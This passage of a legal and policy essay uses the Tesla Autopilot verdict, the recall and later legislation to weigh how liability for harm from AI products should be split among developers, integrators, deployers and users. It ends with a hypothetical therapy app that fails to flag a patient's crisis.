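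The verdict also can't show how much the name "Autopilot" contributed to it. The plaintiffs' lawyers contrasted the name with the terms other carmakers use (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025), but the jurors also heard about the missing safeguards and the crash data. Bloom later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over that data, which Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist and which an independent researcher recovered. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, argues in *Benavides v. Tesla* that the request for punitive damages let in marketing evidence that turned jurors against Tesla. Bloom called the plaintiffs' use of some of Musk's statements "misleading" because the plaintiffs had taken them out of context.

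The judge upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states support the appeal and want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

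Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial*, 2025) and refused a $60 million settlement before the Miami trial. Since losing in Miami, it has mostly settled. In March 2026 it settled with the family of Jeremy Banner, who died when his Model 3 hit a lorry (Sri, *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Days Before Separate Trial*, 2026). In June it settled over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving, and by then Electrek had counted six known settlements since the verdict (*Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash*). It settled the Mendoza case in September (Electrek, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The terms are secret, and a settlement doesn't establish fault, but the change suggests that Tesla now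 thinks juries are a serious risk.

### What the recall required

In December 2023, more than four years after the Key Largo crash, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had investigated hundreds of crashes. It found 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

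Tesla had warned drivers all along, so more text in the manual wouldn't have closed that gap. NHTSA objected that the system was easy to use where it didn't work well and allowed too much inattention. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver. Because crashes continued, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update was enough, Electrek reports. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could switch it off again.

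On this view, a supplier that can predict a kind of misuse has to design against it, however clearly it warns people not to do it. An AI product can record warning signs too. Suppose Nurse Nell shows a carer a message to confirm each dose with a pharmacist, and its logs show that she dismissed the message within a second 23 times in a month. Its maker would then have the same kind of evidence that Tesla had about McGee.

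### Where the burden could fall

One answer is the user who ignored the warning, on the grounds that an adult who understands a risk and takes it anyway should bear the result, and that no product is safe against every reckless customer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade groups, also argues that if companies must pay whenever someone abuses a safety feature, they will leave the feature out, and careful users will lose its protection. The brief contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash.

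But Benavides Leon and Angulo didn't ignore any warning. McGee's carelessness is a reason for him to pay, but it doesn't explain why Tesla shouldn't. The point about 2019 technology is also weaker than it looks, because Cadillac's Super Cruise, already on sale in 2018, worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Defenders of user responsibility can reply that dividing fault by percentage already accounts for all this, since Tesla paid compensation only for its third.

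Their argument works less well for most AI products. McGee would have seen the stop sign if he had looked up, but a resident usually can't spot a wrong answer about her pills.

The company that made the claim chose the words and profits from them, and it could easily have avoided liability by not exaggerating. But it can be hard to prove that the words caused the harm. McGee said that Musk's statements hadn't affected his decision to buy the car, and his beliefs came partly from videos he only vaguely remembered. A rule that covers only explicit claims could also reward a company that makes none and relies on a suggestive product name to attract buyers.

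Courts can make proof easier by asking what an ordinary customer would have believed, as Bloom did. The supplier no longer benefits from silence if it also has a duty to state the product's limits.

One view is that the company that could prevent the harm most cheaply should answer for it, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Under a related test, from a 1947 American case about a runaway barge, a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

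The driver is the person who can most easily prevent any single crash, because it only takes looking up. But drivers get distracted, and no message will stop all of them from doing so. A software change across a fleet of two million cars can protect people from lapses that reminders would not prevent. Plaintiffs' experts testified that Tesla had the technology to keep Autopilot off roads like the one in Key Largo.

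The Chamber objects that after an accident, judges and juries see the benefits of a missing feature and overlook its drawbacks. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. This risk is real, but it doesn't apply to all three features the plaintiffs wanted, since disabling Autopilot on unsuitable roads causes no needless braking. Under Florida law, courts also judge a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product.

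After a fatal crash in 2016, federal accident investigators recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't, and Judge Bloom held that a jury could see this as reckless disregard for life. But in an earlier ruling in the Banner case, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages because the record didn't show that Tesla knew its system was likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

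In a deployment chain, knowledge and control usually belong to different companies. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that a company can fairly be held accountable only if it has both. Basing accountability on knowledge also rewards a company that never looks at its logs. The usual answer is to hold companies to what they should have known, so ignorance is a poor defence for a company that had the records and didn't read them.

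**The developer should answer for it, because it can pay.** A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, as the economist Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a small app company has $500,000, and each year there is a 1% chance that its product causes $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a $20,000 fix would be well worth it. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5,000, and it skips the fix. Air AI had to pay only a tiny part of the judgment against it, and nobody can identify the owners of many shadow APIs. Victims of companies like these may have nobody but the developer to sue.

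If developers had to pay for all the harm, those that let people download their models might stop publishing them, because they can't see how people use a model or withdraw it once it has been downloaded. Researchers and small firms would then lose access, and power would shift further towards the few companies that rent out their models. Integrators would also have less reason to be careful if someone richer always paid. And since many shadow APIs don't serve the model they advertise, a developer could end up paying for harm done by another company's model.

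A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It could make the developer the payer of last resort only where the developer sells access and can cut it off, and it could require integrators in risky fields such as health to carry insurance. But insurers would need to estimate how often these products fail, and developers and integrators publish little information about this.

**Everyone who contributed to the misuse should answer for it.** Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any responsible company, which is then left to recover what it can of the others' shares. This means the companies, which have the contracts and logs, have to work out who in the chain did what, rather than the victim. Reed and colleagues reach a similar position for regulation. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and allocate the rest by contribution, knowledge, control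 and ability to prevent the harm.

The main drawback of joint liability is that a solvent company may pay far more than its share when the others go bankrupt. A developer with standard terms can also undo the division of blame by making a small app firm promise to cover the developer's losses. Lawmakers could forbid such terms for injuries, though large companies would then probably charge small customers more for access. Joint liability still seems the best default for bystanders and patients, who had no say in the contracts and couldn't have chosen a richer supplier.

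### When the user means harm

Whoever sets out to hurt someone, like the visitor who asks a resident's tablet for a fatal dose, answers for it first, usually in a criminal court. A deliberate act by someone else often ends a careless supplier's liability, but not if the supplier's job was to guard against that kind of act, as when a locksmith fits a lock that doesn't work and a burglar gets in.

If the false claim in the listing led the manager to leave the tablets unlocked, the app's maker should bear part of the loss, even though the visitor never believed the claim.

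Some sellers instead advertise that a chatbot has no safeguards and will answer anything. If the claim is true, deception law offers little basis for a case, and the claim matters mainly as evidence of the seller's intent. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a tool with the aim of promoting its use for copyright infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the tool also has lawful uses. Courts may not extend that rule beyond copyright, but the reasoning fits a seller who offers a chatbot for fraud. The FTC's test would also cover such a seller, because it applies to suppliers who know that a customer will use the product to break the law.

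Security testers and novelists have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less, so the absence of safeguards shouldn't be enough by itself to hold a seller responsible for misuse. An advertisement that names a crime, or hints at one, is much stronger evidence against the seller. The developer of the underlying model may not know that the seller exists, and should answer for misuse only if it learned of the offer and kept supplying access.

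### How the rules now divide the burden

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes software a product; several companies can each owe the full amount |
| California AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Proposed in September 2025 | Would allow federal product liability suits over AI systems |
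| RISE Act (US) | Proposed in June 2025 | Would protect developers when professionals use their tools |
| Florida SB 1616 | Died in committee on 13 March 2026 | Would have limited the liability of driver-assistance makers |

The EU directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that a company was careless. The harm can include a medically recognised psychological injury. An app that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it later.

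Several companies in a supply chain can owe compensation. They include the manufacturer, any company that puts its own name on the product, and the maker of a defective component, such as a model inside an app. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. A shop can become liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online platform if its listing would lead an average consumer to think the platform was the seller.

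Courts must consider how a company presented a product and the product's reasonably foreseeable use, so an exaggerated listing can help prove a defect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The directive's preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration, and states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This rule would have helped the plaintiffs in Miami.

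The directive also treats a third party's fault differently from Florida law. If a European court had found the same defect and the same $129 million loss, Tesla would have owed the bystanders the full amount, though it could have recovered McGee's 67% from him if national law allowed. Tesla would not have owed the additional $200 million, because the directive provides only for compensation.

It has gaps that matter for AI. Only individuals can claim, so a care home can't use it to recover its own losses. Information doesn't count as a product, so companies will probably argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is just information, while an injured person will argue that the software producing it is defective. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, which partly addresses the concern about open models, but a company that builds such software into its own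 product is still liable for the result. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services.

California's AB 316 is much narrower. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did it on its own. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. Air Canada couldn't defend itself in California now by blaming its chatbot, but a developer could still blame the app-maker.

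The two federal bills would have opposite effects on developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer for bad design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. It would also treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially changes the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect a developer from most lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its tool for a client, as long as the developer has published documents describing the model and its known failures. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass before then.

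Florida's failed bill could return too. According to Electrek, its sponsor can refile it next session and is in line to lead the state Senate after the 2030 elections. The arguments for the bill overlapped with those the state's attorney general later made for Tesla in the Eleventh Circuit.

### A therapy app in a chain of clinics

Suppose a ten-person firm builds a therapy app on Larkfield 2, and a chain of clinics sells it to patients for use between appointments. Larkfield's system card reports that the model missed signs of a crisis in 12 of 200 test conversations, or 6%. Larkfield's terms require a clinician to review conversations every day. One night a patient tells the app that she can't cope and may not be safe. The app offers her a breathing exercise and alerts nobody. She spends weeks in hospital, and her losses total $1 million.

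The app's firm advertised that the app "detects every crisis" even though it had read the system card and knew the claim was false. It could also have fixed the product, so it should carry most of the loss. Larkfield should carry very little, since it published the failure rate and the required safeguard. If the clinics dropped the daily review because they believed the advertisement, they share the blame, but less than if they had never asked for any evidence.

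The answer changes if the firm described the app accurately and the clinics' marketing staff wrote "as safe as seeing your therapist". The clinics should then answer first, because the patient relied on their words and they owed her a professional duty that no software firm did. The firm would share responsibility if it had seen the brochure and kept supplying the app, or if the app was unsafe however the clinics described it.

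If Larkfield's sales team had given the firm a slide calling the model "clinically safe", and the firm had copied it in good faith, both would owe the patient compensation, and the firm should be able to recover most of what it paid from Larkfield. The result would be similar if nobody had written anything false but Larkfield had replaced the model without notice and the share of missed crises had risen from 6% to 15%. The advertising and the review schedule would then be based on a test of a model no longer in use, and only Larkfield could have known.

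The clinics' own records can outweigh all of this. Suppose 60 patients a year bring a crisis to the app. With a 6% miss rate, it will miss about four. If a nurse's daily review costs $40,000 a year and catches three of the four, that is about $13,000 per crisis caught, a small fraction of what this patient lost. A clinic that had found several missed crises in its transcripts and still cancelled the review would be hard to defend, no matter who wrote the advertisement.

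Blaming the patient makes little sense in any version. The app may have displayed a message telling her to phone the clinic in an emergency, but a person in crisis can't be expected to act on it.

The kind of liability matters as much as the shares of blame. Suppose the patient's losses are $1 million, and a court puts 60% of the blame on the firm, 25% on the clinics and 15% on Larkfield, but the firm has only $100,000. If each company owes only its own share, as in Florida, the patient receives $100,000 from the firm, $250,000 from the clinics and $150,000 from Larkfield, which covers half of her losses. Under joint liability, she receives the full $1 million. If the clinics and Larkfield then divide the firm's shortfall in proportion to their own shares, the clinics pay $562,500 and Larkfield pays $337,500, more than twice its share of the blame.

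Larkfield would call that unfair, and in the version where its card was accurate, it would have a good case for bearing no share. Under the EU directive, it would owe the patient nothing if the defect came from how the firm designed the app around the model. The firm would count as the manufacturer, and so would the clinics if they sold the app under their own name.

The RISE Act would protect Larkfield if a therapist had used the app's output in treating the patient, but perhaps not if the patient was talking to it alone at night. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensation from other remedies: stopping a harm, correcting it and preventing the next one. Here the clinics could switch the app off that morning and the firm could change how it responds to a crisis, but only Larkfield could warn every other company that had built on the same model.
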